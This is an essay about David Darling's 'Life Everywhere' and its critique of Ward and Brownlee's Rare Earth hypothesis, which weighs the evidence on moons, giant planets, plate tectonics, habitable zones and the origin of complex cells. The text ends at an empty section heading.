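# David Darling's "Life Everywhere" and its case against the Rare Earth hypothesis

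## The Rare Earth hypothesis and Darling's reply

The Rare Earth hypothesis holds that microbial life may be common in the universe but that complex life (multicellular organisms such as animals and plants) needs a combination of conditions that few planets meet. Peter Ward, a palaeontologist, and Donald Brownlee, an astronomer, both at the University of Washington, set it out in *Rare Earth: Why Complex Life Is Uncommon in the Universe* (2000). They offered it partly as an answer to the Fermi paradox, which asks why we have seen no extraterrestrial civilisations when the universe has so many old planets. If they are wrong, the paradox needs another explanation, possibly something that happens to civilisations like ours later in their development.

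A year later the English astronomer and science writer David Darling published *Life Everywhere* (2001), a general introduction to astrobiology, the study of life in the universe. Darling has a doctorate in astronomy from Manchester and, according to the bookseller Powell's, has written about forty science books. The sixth of the book's nine chapters, "Rare Earths and Hidden Agendas", is devoted to Ward and Brownlee. His main complaint is that they described how complex life arose on Earth without showing that such life needs the Earth's peculiarities.

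### Ward and Brownlee's conditions

The hypothesis starts from the premise that simple organisms can exist in harsh conditions while complex ones need much milder and more stable conditions, as Ward argued in an interview for NOVA's *How Rare Is the Earth?* Animals also took far longer to appear on Earth than microbes did, and sudden environmental changes kill them off more easily. A planet fit for animals therefore has to stay mild for billions of years, and most of Ward and Brownlee's conditions concern how a planet becomes and stays stable.

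Astronomy's *Rare Earth hypothesis* (2022), an article for which both men explained their view, lists the main ones:

- a favourable place in the galaxy
- a stable orbit around a long-lived star that gives off little ultraviolet light
- gas giants further out, to shield the planet from debris
- a suitable mass and axial tilt
- plate tectonics
- a global magnetic field

*Goldilocks factor makes life unique* (2001) explains how some of these are supposed to work. It is a favourable review in Times Higher Education by Monica Grady, then head of petrology at the Natural History Museum in London. Plate tectonics drives a cycle in which weathering rock draws carbon dioxide out of the air, and this cycle regulates the planet's temperature. The Moon steadies the Earth's spin axis. Without it, the gravitational pulls of the Sun and Jupiter would change the planet's tilt and, with it, the climate.

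Ward and Brownlee argued that animal life depended on past events as well as these standing conditions. About 550 million years ago, a wide variety of animals appeared in the oceans during the Cambrian explosion. Ward and Brownlee attributed this to a combination of environmental and evolutionary causes, possibly including a shift in the direction of the Earth's axis. Grady remarked that if animal life needs such a combination, its rarity elsewhere should not be surprising. Darling disputes that animal life needs it.

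### The Rare Earth equation

Ward and Brownlee put their conditions into a product modelled on the Drake equation, the formula that astronomers use to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy might be sending out signals. Theirs gives N, the number of planets in the Milky Way with complex life:

N = N∗ × n_e × f_g × f_p × f_pm × f_i × f_c × f_l × f_m × f_j × f_me

| Factor | Meaning | What Ward and Brownlee, or later accounts of the equation, suggest |
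|---|---|---|
| N∗ | stars in the Milky Way | 100 to 500 billion |
| n_e | average number of planets in a star's habitable zone, where water stays liquid | at most about 1 |
| f_g | fraction of stars in the galactic habitable zone, the part of the galaxy with enough heavy elements for rocky planets and few enough hazards for complex life to last | about 0.1 |
| f_p | fraction of stars with planets | no figure |
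| f_pm | fraction of planets that are rocky, not gaseous | no figure |
| f_i | fraction of habitable planets where microbial life arises | unlikely to be small |
| f_c | fraction of planets where complex life evolves | may be small: for 80% of the time since life began, the Earth had only bacteria |
| f_l | fraction of a planet's lifespan during which complex life is present | limited, because stars brighten with age |
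| f_m | fraction of habitable planets with a large moon | small, if such moons come from giant collisions |
| f_j | fraction of planetary systems with large Jupiter-like planets | could be large |
| f_me | fraction of planets with few enough mass extinctions | may be small |

Ward and Brownlee never computed N, because no one can do more than guess at many of the factors, but a rough calculation shows the scale of their claim. High estimates for the first two terms, 500 billion stars with one habitable-zone planet each, give 5 × 10^11 planets. If the other nine factors multiply to 10^-10, the expected number of planets with complex life in the Milky Way is 50. If they multiply to 10^-12, the expected number is 0.5, and the existence of even one, the Earth, is lucky.

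No single factor has to be extreme to give either product. Nine factors of about 1 in 13 multiply to 10^-10, and nine of about 1 in 22 multiply to 10^-12. The argument is strong in that a series of moderately demanding conditions is enough to leave a galaxy without complex life. However, a factor belongs in the product only if complex life requires the condition it represents, and this is the argument's weak point. Suppose one habitable planet in a hundred has a large moon. If animals do not need one, f_m drops out and the estimate rises a hundredfold, from 0.5 planets to 50, without any new observation of a planet.

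Ward and Brownlee's equation also stops at complex life, whereas the Drake equation includes the chance that living things become intelligent and build transmitters. Even if fifty planets had something like trees and fish, there might be only one civilisation.

### Darling's case for abundant life

Darling's positive case begins with life's early appearance on Earth. In Salon's *We’ve got company* (2001), an interview he gave soon after the book came out, he cited evidence that life on Earth goes back at least 3.8 billion years and inferred that it began by about 4 billion years ago, when debris from space was still bombarding the planet heavily. He reasoned that if life started so soon under such conditions, it may start easily.

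Darling then argued that life could start in a wider range of places. Extremophiles are microbes that thrive in places that would kill most organisms, such as sulphurous hot springs, rock deep underground and the floor of the deep ocean, and some of them live without sunlight. Darling pointed out that life may have begun underground or beside hydrothermal vents, where hot water comes up through the sea floor, rather than in the warm, sunlit surface water that biologists since Darwin had pictured. The older view made the Earth look special, but he expected underground and vent settings to be fairly typical of planets.

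Darling also thought life's ingredients were common. Some meteorites contain amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and clouds between the stars contain organic matter, which comets and asteroids deliver to young planets. According to Dennis Littrell's Goodreads review of *Life Everywhere*, the book also argues that matter tends to organise itself, so life may follow almost inevitably from the nature of matter and energy. Littrell mentions Darling's account of "leaky membranes" that could have been forerunners of the first cells. The argument from self-organisation is the boldest part of the positive case and the least secure, since a membrane that forms by itself is still far from being a cell that copies itself.

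The discovery of exoplanets, planets around other stars, provided possible places for life. Astronomers had found the first ones around sunlike stars only in 1995, and when Darling spoke to Salon they knew of some sixty, all gas giants. He reasonably expected smaller ones to turn up as instruments improved, because big planets are the easiest to detect. The planets known in 2001 showed that planetary systems are common, but they provided very little evidence about whether Earth-like planets are. By October 2026, the count of known exoplanets had reached 6,534.

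In our solar system, Darling thought microbes might be living now on Mars and on Jupiter's moon Europa, which probably has an ocean under its ice. He called chains of magnetite crystals in a Martian meteorite the best evidence yet of life elsewhere. On Earth, only bacteria were known to make crystals of this kind. He also reported the critics' answer that chemistry alone might produce them in ways nobody had yet looked for.

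Nearly all of this evidence concerns microbes, and Ward and Brownlee agree that microbial life might be widespread. Their first chapter, "Why life might be widespread in the universe", covers the same hot springs and ocean floors, and in their equation f_i is probably not small. A reader could accept everything Darling wrote about extremophiles, meteorites and Europa and still firmly support the Rare Earth hypothesis. The disagreement is over f_c and the factors that follow it. Darling told Salon that some of the astrobiologists he had talked to had some sympathy for Ward and Brownlee's idea, but that most wanted to keep a more open mind because they saw no reason why complex life should need an exact duplicate of the Earth's history.

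Darling had less to offer on complex life itself. Writing in Skeptical Inquirer (2006), he summarized the book as claiming that life on Earth has tended to grow more complex from the outset, not just over the past few hundred million years. Littrell adds that the book appeals to convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits such as eyes or wings in separate lineages. Supporters of the Rare Earth hypothesis say that cosmic catastrophes will usually destroy the chances of complex life. Darling replied that the catastrophe at the end of the Cretaceous period, which killed the dinosaurs, was the very reason that high intelligence developed on Earth. Grady had counted the same impact among humanity's luckiest breaks. It is hard to see how anyone could settle which reading is right with only one planet as evidence. Darling more or less conceded this in his Skeptical Inquirer piece, where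 he called all current hypotheses about extraterrestrial life "nothing more than opinions based on inference and one data point", a description that covers his own book as well as "Rare Earth".

### The charge against Guillermo Gonzalez

The "hidden agendas" of Darling's chapter title concern Guillermo Gonzalez, an astronomer who worked at the University of Washington and advised Ward and Brownlee. Darling told Salon that a pastor had given his wife a pamphlet arguing that life is unique to a divinely created Earth, and that he noticed Gonzalez's name among its authors. He wrote to Ward to ask how much Gonzalez had influenced *Rare Earth*. By Darling's account, Ward answered that Gonzalez had been "a major influence" on his view of which features of the Earth matter for complex life. Darling then asked whether Ward knew that Gonzalez also wrote as a Christian apologist in defence of intelligent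 design, the doctrine that features of nature show the work of a designer. Ward said he hadn't known, and wrote to Gonzalez for an explanation. Gonzalez replied that he made no apology for the fact that his religious beliefs and his science affect each other.

According to Littrell, part of the evidence is on page 112 of the book, where Darling cites an article by Gonzalez published by Reasons to Believe, a Christian organisation in California. That article, Ross and Gonzalez's *Live Here or Nowhere*, does end with the sentence Littrell quotes. Ross and Gonzalez argue that the Sun orbits the galaxy at the co-rotation radius, the distance at which a star goes round at the same rate as the spiral arms and so stays between two of them. Most stars eventually drift into an arm, where conditions are dangerous for life. They conclude that the Sun's fine-tuned location "powerfully suggests divine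 design".

Gonzalez published his beliefs under his own name, so they are not in doubt. The claim that he influenced Ward rests on Darling's report of a private exchange, from which Darling chose what to quote. Darling reported no answer from Brownlee. The exchange does not show that religion shaped *Rare Earth*. Darling himself told Salon that Ward and Brownlee "were not in any way affected by religious belief" in writing it, and that Gonzalez was a very competent astronomer. Littrell, who called the disclosure a bombshell, took more from it than Darling claimed in the interview. A reviewer for the California Academy of Sciences had already praised *Rare Earth* in 2000 for relying on "not one whit of religious determinism".

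Gonzalez later made the design argument at book length. Publishers Weekly's review *The Privileged Planet* describes his book with Jay Richards as a defence of intelligent design based on the make-up of the Earth. In an email headed *Privileged Planet*, PvM (2007) told a discussion list on science and religion that Ward was on record as calling the book's conclusions rubbish while thinking highly of Gonzalez's research on habitable zones. If that is accurate, Ward was right to judge the research separately from the book's conclusions.

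Proving a religious motive would not refute the argument. Rejecting a claim because of its origin rather than the evidence is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Ross and Gonzalez took the astronomy in their co-rotation argument from a 1999 paper by two Russian astronomers, and anyone can check it by comparing the Sun's orbital speed with that of the spiral arms. The astronomer Karen Masters has calculated that the Sun passes through a major spiral arm about every 100 million years, which counts against the claim regardless of Gonzalez's religious beliefs. Inferring a designer from the Sun's favorable position is a separate step, and Ward and Brownlee never take it. They attribute the Earth's good fortune to chance.

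A motive is still a reason to look for omissions. An adviser who wants the Earth to be special may pass on every feature that suggests it is and leave out the rest, and authors who trust his list will repeat his bias. The remedy is to go through the features one at a time. Darling had a stake in the answer too, though neither man's motive is an argument against his position. Darling told Salon that he worried about the 100,000 copies *Rare Earth* had sold, because a public convinced that space held little but "bugs" might stop supporting the research that could settle the question.

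### How reviewers received *Life Everywhere*

Albert Harrison of the University of California, Davis, reviewed *Life Everywhere* warmly for the SETI League, a group that promotes the search for signals from other civilisations. He called Darling a careful scientist who separates hypothesis from fact, and expected members to enjoy his "provocative analysis" of Ward and Brownlee. He also mentioned a series of hostile anonymous reviews that appeared online soon after publication, which he attributed to the reviewers' politics, since some favoured creation science and others new-age thinking. This is again an argument from motive, this time in Darling's favour, and it does not settle whether any of their criticisms were valid.

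Ordinary readers disagreed mostly about the Rare Earth chapter. Littrell thought it destroyed Ward and Brownlee's argument point by point. The blogger CyberKitten (2023), who had read *Rare Earth* the year before, sided with Darling in *Just Finished Reading* and dismissed the supposed need for a large moon as special pleading. But one reader on Goodreads, who otherwise liked the book, wrote that Darling "lost his way for a chapter that distilled into a rant". Another compared him to a trial lawyer who pokes holes in the opposing evidence and questions the motives of its advocates, but did not sense that he was hiding anything. Both readers objected to the chapter's tone and slant, and neither tried to show that a particular condition on Ward and Brownlee's list is necessary.

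James Kasting, a Penn State geoscientist who works on habitable zones, called Darling's book "a thoughtful response to the Rare Earth hypothesis" in a comment that Powell's reprints. He had at first called *Rare Earth* a must-read, but then published a highly critical review in which he challenged its conditions as too restrictive.

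## Whether Earth's unusual features are necessary for complex life

Darling's main complaint depends on the difference between unusual features and essential ones. Every planet is unusual in some way, but an unusual feature lowers the odds of complex life elsewhere only if complex life needs it. Without proof of that need, Ward and Brownlee's list of Earth's unusual features doesn't show how common complex life is.

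The planetary scientist David Grinspoon made the same point using his cat Wookie in *Rare Earth Debate* (2002), a five-part exchange in which Ward and Brownlee took part. Wookie had gone from near-starvation in an alley to life as a pet through a long series of accidents, so Wookie's existence was very improbable. It follows that cats exactly like Wookie are rare, but not that cats in general are. Grinspoon added that life adapts to its planet, so intelligent creatures elsewhere would notice how well their planet's oddities suited them, and might wrongly conclude that complex life was impossible without those oddities.

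The cat analogy works well against anyone who multiplies together the probabilities of all Earth's unusual features. But cats need food even if they don't need alleys, and the analogy doesn't show whether a large moon is necessary, like food, or incidental, like an alley.

### How much a requirement matters

The earlier example, in which dropping the need for a large moon raised the estimate a hundredfold, assumed that 1% of habitable planets have one. In *How common are Earth-Moon planetary systems?* (2011), Elser, Moore and colleagues estimated the fraction by simulating how Earth-like planets form in the habitable zone. They looked for collisions with the right energy and geometry to leave a moon-forming disc in orbit, then considered how the resulting moons would evolve. They concluded that more than 1 in 12 rocky planets has a massive moon, with a low estimate of 1 in 45 and a high estimate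 of 1 in 4. On these figures, dropping the requirement raises the result about twelvefold, with a range of 4 to 45 times.

Darling also doesn't have to show that moonless planets are just as good, because a rare feature severely limits complex life only if planets without it have almost no chance by comparison. If 1% of planets have a moon, as before, and a moonless planet has a tenth of the chance of a planet with one, the factor becomes 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.1), or about 0.11, and the estimate still rises elevenfold. Even if moonless planets had only a hundredth of the chance, they would be common enough to account for about half of all planets with complex life.

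### The observation selection effect

The best reply to Darling is that the Earth is not a fair sample of planets, because observers can only find themselves where observers could arise. Philosophers and scientists call this bias an observation selection effect. In *Is Earth Special?*, the geoscientist David Waltham explains that if complex life needs a long-lived magnetic field, every observer will live on a planet that has one, however rare such planets are. The Earth would look hospitable to us whether planets like it were common or almost unique. So the lack of proof that a feature is essential does not show that life can do without it.

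The same effect weakens Darling's argument from life's early start. Life may have appeared within 200 million years of the first liquid water, but Waltham points out that intelligent observers may take billions of years to evolve, while planets may stay habitable for only a few billion. If so, a planet where life started late would become uninhabitable before observers could evolve, and observers would always find that life on their own planet started early, even if early starts were rare. Life may still start easily, but its early start on Earth is poor evidence for that.

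None of this proves Ward and Brownlee right. If complex life needs a large moon, we were certain to have one. If it doesn't, the chance was about 1 in 12 on Elser and colleagues' central figure. The resulting ratio of 12 to 1 overstates the evidence for the requirement, because people who discuss the Moon usually chose it because it was odd. Waltham compares planets to pebbles on a beach, each with so many properties that a few are almost bound to be outliers. Someone who checked a hundred irrelevant features of the Earth would expect to find about ten that only a tenth of planets share. The case for any particular requirement therefore needs an explanation of why complex life would depend on the feature, as well as evidence that the feature is rare.

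For each feature, Ward and Brownlee would have to show how planets without it lose complex life, that the feature is rare, and that its rarity isn't already counted in another factor. Darling would have to show that planets without it can stay suitable for long enough, or that something else can do the same job. Ramses Ramirez, Kasting's former doctoral student, reexamined the conditions in Kasting's review using newer evidence. In *A 20th Anniversary Review of Ward and Brownlee's 'Rare Earth'*, Ramirez (2020) describes Kasting's review as positive overall, a more favorable description than others have given. Kasting argued that many of Ward and Brownlee's points could equally support the view that complex life is common.

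### A large moon

The Earth's axis traces a circle once every 26,000 years, or about 50 arcseconds a year (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The gravity of the other planets rocks the plane of the Earth's orbit at several slower rates, and the closest important one is about 26 arcseconds a year. If the axis moved at one of these rates, small pushes would add up, as they do on a swing, and the tilt could change a great deal. The Moon's pull keeps the axis moving too fast for this to happen.

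In *Stabilization of the Earth's obliquity by the Moon*, Laskar, Joutel and Robutel (1993) calculated Earth's axial tilt over 18 million years for starting values from 0° to 170°, in steps of 0.1°. With the Moon, today's tilt stays within about 1.3° of its 23.3° average. Without the Moon, the axis precesses more slowly, at about 16 arcseconds a year, and the tilt becomes chaotic and could range from nearly 0° to about 85°. Even from a small starting value, it could pass 50° within a few million years. In *The Moon and the Origin of Life on Earth*, Laskar (1993) thought it very likely that the resulting climate changes would have "markedly disturbed" the development of organised life.

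However, 85° is how far the tilt could eventually go, and a planet may take a very long time to get there. *Obliquity variations of a moonless Earth* (Lissauer, Barnes and Chambers, 2012) simulated moonless Earths with various starting conditions for up to 4 billion years. The tilt typically stayed in a band 20° to 25° wide for hundreds of millions of years. As long as the planets' orbits behaved normally, no run covered more than 65% of the range that Laskar and colleagues had mapped. Lissauer and colleagues concluded that an Earth-like planet does not seem to need a large moon on the timescales relevant to advanced life.

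Li and Batygin (2014), in *On the Spin-axis Dynamics of a Moonless Earth*, worked out why the tilt stays confined. Without the Moon there are two strongly chaotic zones, from 0° to 45° and from 65° to 85°, with a weakly chaotic bridge between them. The time needed to cross each region is roughly

t ≈ (Δ cos ε)² / D

where ε is the tilt, Δ cos ε is the change in its cosine across the region, and D measures how fast the tilt wanders. In the two zones D is about 10^-8 per year, which gives crossing times of about 7.5 and 10 million years. On the bridge D is only about 5 × 10^-11 per year, so crossing takes about 2 billion years. A moonless planet that started with our tilt would probably stay below 45° for a very long time, although it could wander widely below that.

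Ramirez still thinks Ward and Brownlee are probably right about the Moon. He estimates that without it Earth's tilt would swing by about 50°, roughly twice the range Lissauer and colleagues typically found, and he expects the temperature changes to be catastrophic for complex life. A thick carbon dioxide atmosphere would even out the temperatures, but animals like ours couldn't breathe it. Even a 20° swing would be large compared with today's 2.4°, which *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2023) notes is enough to change ice cover and global temperature measurably. Li and Batygin call it debatable whether larger variations would make a planet uninhabitable. The remaining dispute is mostly about how well complex life could cope with the climate.

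Waltham objects, more basically, that removing the Moon from today's Earth is the wrong experiment. Lunar tides have been slowing the Earth's rotation for billions of years, so a planet that never had a large moon might spin faster. According to *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, a moonless Earth with twice the present spin would have avoided the instability. Laskar and colleagues still found chaos at 1.6 times the present rate, so the outcome depends on the initial spin.

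Waltham also calculated that a moonless planet in the habitable zone of a star with about 0.8 of the Sun's mass would experience as much total tidal force as the Earth does from the Sun and Moon together. Its axis could be stable without a moon, and stars smaller than the Sun are more common than stars like it. A large moon can also make its planet's axis less stable, because it slows the planet's rotation faster than a small one would. Waltham estimated that a Moon about 10% more massive would have made the Earth's axis unstable by now, other things being equal. Another group put the limit at no more than 50% extra mass.

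The case for the Moon as a necessary stabiliser has therefore weakened considerably, though the Moon may have mattered in other ways. Waltham thinks it plausible that the Moon-forming collision stirred the Earth's core and mantle, which could have helped to start the magnetic field and plate tectonics. In that case, complex life would need a suitable collision rather than a stable axis. Astronomers can't yet check Elser and colleagues' estimate against real planets. *The JWST Search for Earth-Luna Analogs* (2026), which looked for moons around the planets TOI 700 d and e, gives only upper limits.

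### Jupiter as a shield

Earlier research supported Ward and Brownlee's claim that Jupiter shields Earth from impacts. Ramirez cites a 1,000- to 10,000-fold reduction in impacts. In *Jupiter – friend or foe?*, Horner and Jones (2008) tested the idea by simulating asteroid-like objects and varying the giant planet's mass. They found that a giant planet can significantly increase the rate of asteroid impacts on Earth.

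*Determining Habitability* (2010) reports that impacts are relatively few if "Jupiter" is very small, rise to a huge peak when it has about the mass of Saturn, and fall again as it gets heavier. Horner and Jones later found much the same for Jupiter-family comets, which have short orbits under Jupiter's influence. *Solar System Physics for Exoplanet Research* (2020) explains that the peak for comets occurs because a planet with about a quarter of Jupiter's mass is heavy enough to send many comets across the Earth's path but too light to throw them out of the system quickly. A heavier planet ejects them sooner, so they have less time to hit anything.

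For both asteroids and Jupiter-family comets, the simulated impact rate without Jupiter was less than a quarter of the rate with it. Jupiter does protect the Earth from comets on very long orbits, but these make up perhaps 5% of impacts, according to *Quantifying Jupiter's influence on the Earth's impact flux* (2012). The Earth therefore has fewer impacts than it would with a planet of Saturn's mass in Jupiter's place, but probably more than it would with no giant planet. The Rare Earth equation depends on the comparison with no giant planet.

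These simulations don't settle the whole history of a planetary system. Waltham notes that some arrangements of giant planets disturb small bodies so strongly that the supply runs out, and impacts become less frequent in the long run. Astronomy's *Is Earth the only Goldilocks planet?* (2023) reports simulations by Kevin Grazier in which Jupiter made comets more likely to hit Earth. Grazier argued that this helped life by delivering carbon and other volatile substances. If so, Jupiter helped for nearly the opposite reason to the one Ward and Brownlee gave.

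Dropping this requirement might matter quite a lot. About one planetary system in ten has giants spaced as widely as ours, though Waltham calls the evidence for this rather thin. If complex life needs such giants, the estimate of how common it is falls tenfold. The idea that Jupiter shields Earth from impacts no longer justifies that reduction.

### Plate tectonics

The case that plate tectonics is necessary is much stronger. Plate tectonics keeps the weathering cycle going and carries carbon into the mantle, from which volcanoes can release it again. Sinking plates also cool the planet's interior. In one model that Waltham cites, the mantle has cooled by 600 K over 4.5 billion years but would have warmed by 700 K without plate tectonics. The core has to lose heat to sustain the magnetic field, so a planet without moving plates might lose its field as well as its temperature control.

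In the 2002 debate, Christopher McKay of NASA argued that Mars lost its atmosphere because it had no plate tectonics to recycle the gases that became locked up in minerals. But he didn't think the Earth was ideal either, because its efficient recycling had slowed the build-up of oxygen. He suggested that the best planet for complex life might be something between the two. If he is right, complex life may need some recycling, but less than the Earth has.

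The rarity of plate tectonics is much harder to estimate. Earth is the only one of the Sun's four rocky planets that clearly has it, but four is a tiny sample. Waltham calculated that up to 85% of rocky planets could have large moons before seeing only one in four would be surprising at the 1% level. The same calculation applies to plate tectonics. Venus may have something partway to plate tectonics, and Europa's ice shell has features that resemble spreading ridges and sinking plates. Europa is useful evidence because we don't live there, so our existence didn't guarantee that we would find such features. But rock may behave differently from ice.

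Models disagree about whether plate tectonics is more or less likely on planets larger than the Earth. Geologists' estimates of when it began here range from 4.2 billion to 0.85 billion years ago. Ramirez points out that a late start would mean water alone was not enough to trigger it. Ward and Brownlee argued that plate tectonics required the collision that formed the Moon. If that is true, the requirements for a large moon and plate tectonics overlap, and multiplying the fractions of planets with each as if they were independent will make the Earth look rarer than it is.

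Ward and Brownlee's mechanism is convincing, but no one has a reliable estimate of the fraction of Earth-sized rocky planets with plate tectonics to put into an equation. Waltham concludes that "we simply do not know" whether plate tectonics is common on such planets.

### The galactic habitable zone

Gonzalez, Brownlee and Ward developed the idea of a galactic habitable zone in 2001. Exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts set its inner limit, and a shortage of heavy elements sets its outer limit. Gonzalez and colleagues estimated that at most 5% of the Milky Way's stars are in the zone. Charles Lineweaver and colleagues later calculated that the zone is a ring roughly 23,000 to 29,000 light years from the galaxy's centre, containing no more than 10% of its stars.

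Even if these boundaries are right, they reduce the number of candidates only by a factor of 10 or 20. Ten per cent of the galaxy's stars is still 20 to 40 billion. Ramirez adds that the Sun's neighbours share its favourable position, so location gives little reason to expect our part of the galaxy to be empty.

Darling also questions how special the Sun's composition is. Ward and Brownlee relied on Gonzalez for the claim that the Sun is unusually rich in heavy elements. But about 10% of the stars in Gonzalez's own comparison had a higher ratio of iron to hydrogen, so the Sun is above average but not exceptional. The Sun's calmness looks more unusual, since it is less active than nearly any other Sun-like star that astronomers have measured, although this may be a temporary phase.

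It is hard to tell how much danger complex life can survive. If Masters's calculation is right, the Sun has passed through spiral arms many times, and animals are still here. That doesn't show that the arms are safe, because we could only make this observation from a planet where complex life had survived them. The galactic zone remains a reasonable and fairly mild requirement, though its edges are uncertain.

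### How many Earth-like habitats there may be

Exoplanet discoveries have supported Darling's case most on the early factors of the equation. Ward and Brownlee wrote that only 5% to 6% of the stars studied had planets, but Ramirez reports that nearly all stars are now believed to have them.

Estimates of how many stars have a rocky planet in the habitable zone vary widely. Ramirez gives about 9% for stars ranging from somewhat hotter to somewhat cooler than the Sun, and 15% to 45% for red dwarfs, which are small, cool and the most common kind of star. Waltham gives 20%, plus or minus 14 percentage points, for Earth-mass planets around Sun-like stars. Astronomy cites a 2020 NASA study that estimated that about half of Sun-like stars have potentially habitable rocky planets.

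A planet can have liquid water and still be unfit for animals. Near the outer edge of the usual habitable zone, a planet would need several bars of carbon dioxide to stay warm, where 1 bar is roughly the Earth's air pressure at sea level. Ramirez calculated that many land animals could adapt to no more than about 0.1 bar of carbon dioxide and 2 bars of nitrogen. These limits move the outer edge from 1.67 to 1.31 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and halve the zone's width. He suggests that 5% to 10% of stars might have a rocky planet in this narrower zone. The calculation assumes that animals elsewhere have the same breathing limits as animals on Earth. Darling objected to this kind of assumption, and Ramirez accepts that this one may be wrong.

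Red dwarfs are the other large uncertainty. They can be orders of magnitude brighter when young than later, which may dry out their planets before the stars dim. Their flares may also harm life, and their planets may have one side permanently facing the star. Waltham notes that critics have challenged all these objections.

A cautious estimate can exclude red dwarfs. If the Milky Way has 200 billion stars, about 9% of them, or 18 billion, belong to the Sun's class. If 5% of those have a rocky planet in Ramirez's narrower zone, there are 900 million such planets, and if a tenth of these are in the galactic habitable zone, 90 million remain. This estimate doesn't require a planet like Jupiter or a moon like ours, because the evidence that complex life needs them has weakened. It also omits plate tectonics, which may well be necessary but has no agreed frequency. Four more independent requirements,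 each met by one planet in a hundred, would reduce the expected number from 90 million to about one.

Researchers keep proposing candidates for those further requirements. In 2026 Walton and colleagues argued that a forming planet needs a precise balance of oxygen to keep enough nitrogen and phosphorus in its mantle. Microbes need both elements too, so if this condition is as strict as it sounds, it weakens Darling's case that microbes are abundant, as well as the case for widespread complex life. Astronomy magazine also reports that Giovanni Covone and colleagues studied how efficiently photosynthesis could work on potentially Earth-like planets and concluded that the range suitable for a rich biosphere is "not so wide". Ward and Brownlee have become more confident, and in a follow-up book that the magazine previewed, they suggest that "rare" may not be a strong enough word.

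Waltham found no convincing sign of a selection effect in any single feature he reviewed, but he noticed that several of them have similar lifetimes. He estimates that the Sun will allow life on Earth for a total of about 6.5 billion years and that the Earth's axis will stay stable for about 7.5 billion. The magnetic field and plate tectonics may each last around 10 billion. Different processes control the Sun, the axis and the Earth's internal heat, so there is no obvious reason for these figures to be close. A selection effect could explain the similarity if such conditions usually end too soon for observers to evolve. Planets where all of them last just long enough would then be rare, and planets where some last far longer would be rarer still, so observers would tend to find roughly equal lifetimes. Waltham takes the similarity as tentative support for the view that the Earth is special.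 However, the estimates are rough, with 5 to 27 billion years possible for the magnetic field. The stable axis belongs in the comparison only if complex life needs one, and that is hard to assume given his own review.

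## Whether complex life evolves readily from microbes

Suppose the Milky Way has 90 million planets suitable for complex life, as in the cautious estimate above, and microbes live on all of them. Darling's conclusion still depends on those microbes evolving into something like plants or animals. If that happens on one planet in a thousand, 90,000 planets have complex life. If it happens on one in a billion, Earth is probably the only planet in the galaxy with complex life. The Rare Earth equation calls this chance f_c, and no telescope has measured it. In a talk printed as Astrobiology Magazine's *Our Lonely Galaxy* (2003), Ward said that our ignorance was perhaps greatest in the biology. He asked how often life would appear if the solar system formed again a hundred times, and said nobody could give even a close estimate.

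### Convergence and its limit

Darling's main reason for expecting complex life is convergence. According to Littrell's review on Goodreads, Darling argues that the laws of physics determine which designs work, so some creatures will have wings if there is an atmosphere, fins if there is an ocean and eyes if there is light.

Earth's history supports Darling on this. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) says that image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times. It also mentions the octopus, which uses tools and is highly intelligent, although its last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm.

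But the creatures that evolved these eyes and wings were all animals, with the same complex kind of cell and many of the same genes for building a body. If a trait evolves 40 times within one branch of life, members of that branch must evolve it fairly easily, but this is little evidence of how easily the branch itself arises. Bacteria have had light, air and water for billions of years, and none has evolved into anything like a fish.

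The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues for convergence about as strongly as anyone, yet he endorses the Rare Earth hypothesis. The jacket of his book *Life's Solution*, reproduced by WorldCat, describes eyes, brains, tools and even culture as "very much on the cards". In a review of the book, Campbell (2005) reports Conway Morris's view that, given the right start, intelligent life is almost inevitable and will probably resemble humans. Conway Morris still thinks we may be alone, because Earth-like planets may be much rarer than people hope. These views are consistent, because strong convergence makes eyes and brains likely once animals exist but doesn't increase the number of planets where animals get started.

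### How eukaryotes arose

Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals, plants and fungi. Bacteria and archaea, which have simpler cells without a nucleus, are called prokaryotes. Eukaryotes most likely began when a bacterium came to live inside an archaeon. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, the structures that supply most eukaryotic cells with energy. All known eukaryotes descend from one common ancestor, so their origin is the obvious candidate for a rare event in the evolution of animals from microbes.

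The biochemist Nick Lane argues that complex cells could not have evolved without such a merger. Prokaryotes make most of their energy at their outer membrane. A bigger cell needs more membrane, and Lane argues that it also needs copies of its genes near that membrane to control the process. In *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, he compares a giant bacterium with an amoeba, giving each 100 billion letters of DNA and 26,000 local copies of the controlling genome. Each of the bacterium's copies has to be its whole genome of 3.8 million letters, so together they take up 98.8 billion letters, or about 99% of its DNA. The amoeba's mitochondria need only 30,000 letters each, so their copies take up 780 million, less than 1%. Nearly all the rest of the amoeba's DNA is free to evolve new functions.

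Other biologists dispute the energy advantage. In *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, Lynch and Marinov (2017) concluded that eukaryotes are no more energy-efficient than prokaryotes, and saw no reason to think that moving energy production onto internal membranes directly caused the transition to eukaryotes. Gerlitz and colleagues checked the published values behind that analysis and, in *Elusive data underlying debate at the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, reported irregularities. Lynch and Marinov (2018) replied in *Response to Martin and colleagues* that they had already dealt with the complaint and that it changed none of their conclusions. Lane's side also has a data problem. *Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic barrier to genome complexity* points out that he and William Martin based their original comparison on just 12 eukaryotes and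 55 prokaryotes.

Lynch has predicted that *E. coli* bacteria with excess energy should become substantially more complex after a few years in a bioreactor. *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose* replies that growing cells have no excess energy, and that nobody has reported *E. coli* turning into yeast in 75,000 generations.

This dispute matters to Darling because if complexity can build up gradually, there may be no single unlikely event for other planets to repeat. Theories based on the merger imply a sudden jump, as *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* explains, while gradualist theories don't. But even if Lane is right that a merger was necessary, mergers need not be rare. Their frequency depends on how often one prokaryote can get inside another and survive there. Eukaryotes swallow other cells using machinery that prokaryotes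 lack, so it is hard to see how the first host took in another cell. *Breath-giving cooperation*, a review of theories about mitochondria, offers a partial answer. Some eukaryotes that have lost their mitochondria have about 10,000 genes, barely more than large prokaryotes, which suggests that cells could swallow others before they had mitochondria.

### Bostrom's two signs of an improbable step

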